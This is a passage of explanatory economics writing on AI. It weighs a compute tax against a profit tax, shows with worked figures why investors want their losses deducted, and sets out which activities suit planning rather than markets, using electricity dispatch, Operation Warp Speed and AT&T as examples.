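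A tax on compute is easier to collect than a tax on profit, because chips and power stations are hard to hide. But it can stop useful work. Suppose an hour of compute costs $2 and reading scans with it is worth $2.30 to a hospital. A tax of 50 cents an hour makes the work unprofitable, so the hospital stops doing it and the government collects nothing. A 25 per cent tax on the 30 cents of profit collects 7.5 cents, and the hospital still reads the scans. A compute tax makes more sense if the aim is to slow AI down, or to make companies pay for harm that increases with the amount of computing.

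Opponents of taxing AI profits say that investors need large rewards because most of their bets fail. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of five companies. Four fail and the fifth becomes worth $8 billion, for a total gain of $3 billion. If the government takes half of the winner's $7 billion gain and ignores the failures, the investor loses $500 million overall. If she can deduct her losses, the tax is $1.5 billion and she keeps the other $1.5 billion. A tax that takes half the shares of every successful company has the same problem.

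### Which activities to plan

None of these proposals would use AI to plan the production of ordinary goods such as steel or bread. A mixed economy could plan some activities and leave the rest to markets. Three features help to identify the activities suited to planning. If output is easy to measure, a planner can check whether a factory has followed its instructions. If the technology is known, the planner can compare the factory with others. If demand is stable, the planner can still use last month's data.

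| Activity | Output easy to measure | Technology known | Demand stable | Arrangement that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching electricity | Yes | Yes | Predictable from hour to hour | Computed plan |
| Reserves of hospital oxygen | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Public orders |
| Ordinary steel | Mostly | Yes | No | Market prices |
| New drugs | Only after years of trials | No | Often | Rival teams, with public buyers |
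| Restaurants | No | Yes | No | Markets |
| AI research | No | No | No | Rival teams |

Oxygen is in the planned group partly because even a small shortage does great harm, and under Weitzman's rule such goods are better suited to orders. Planning also suits producers that are closely linked, as in a power grid, where every plant affects the others within seconds.

Many industries need both state planning and market competition. In 2020 the American government wanted a Covid vaccine quickly but did not know which technology would work, so its programme, Operation Warp Speed, supported six main candidates using three technologies and ordered doses before the results were known. Two candidates received authorisation that December, while a dosing error delayed Sanofi's by about a year. The government decided what it needed and paid for it, but left the methods to rival companies. If it had chosen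 only Sanofi, it would have had no vaccine that winter, however well it managed the factories.

AI could move some activities from one group to another. If cameras and sensors could measure the quality of a restaurant meal, a planner could check it but still could not be sure what people would want next month. Activities can also move the other way. Telephone service was a standard product when AT&T provided nearly all of it, but it became much less predictable once people began connecting computers to the lines.

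If the state tried a plan in one region first and let people there buy elsewhere, their outside purchases would show the planner where the plan was failing and make it harder for officials to hide a failure. Being able to buy elsewhere would also limit the state's power, since officials could not completely cut off a critic's supplies.

Successful planning in the first few sectors would be weak evidence that planning would work in the rest, because the first planners can still use prices from the remaining markets. Planners of a power grid, for example, can look up the market price of copper.
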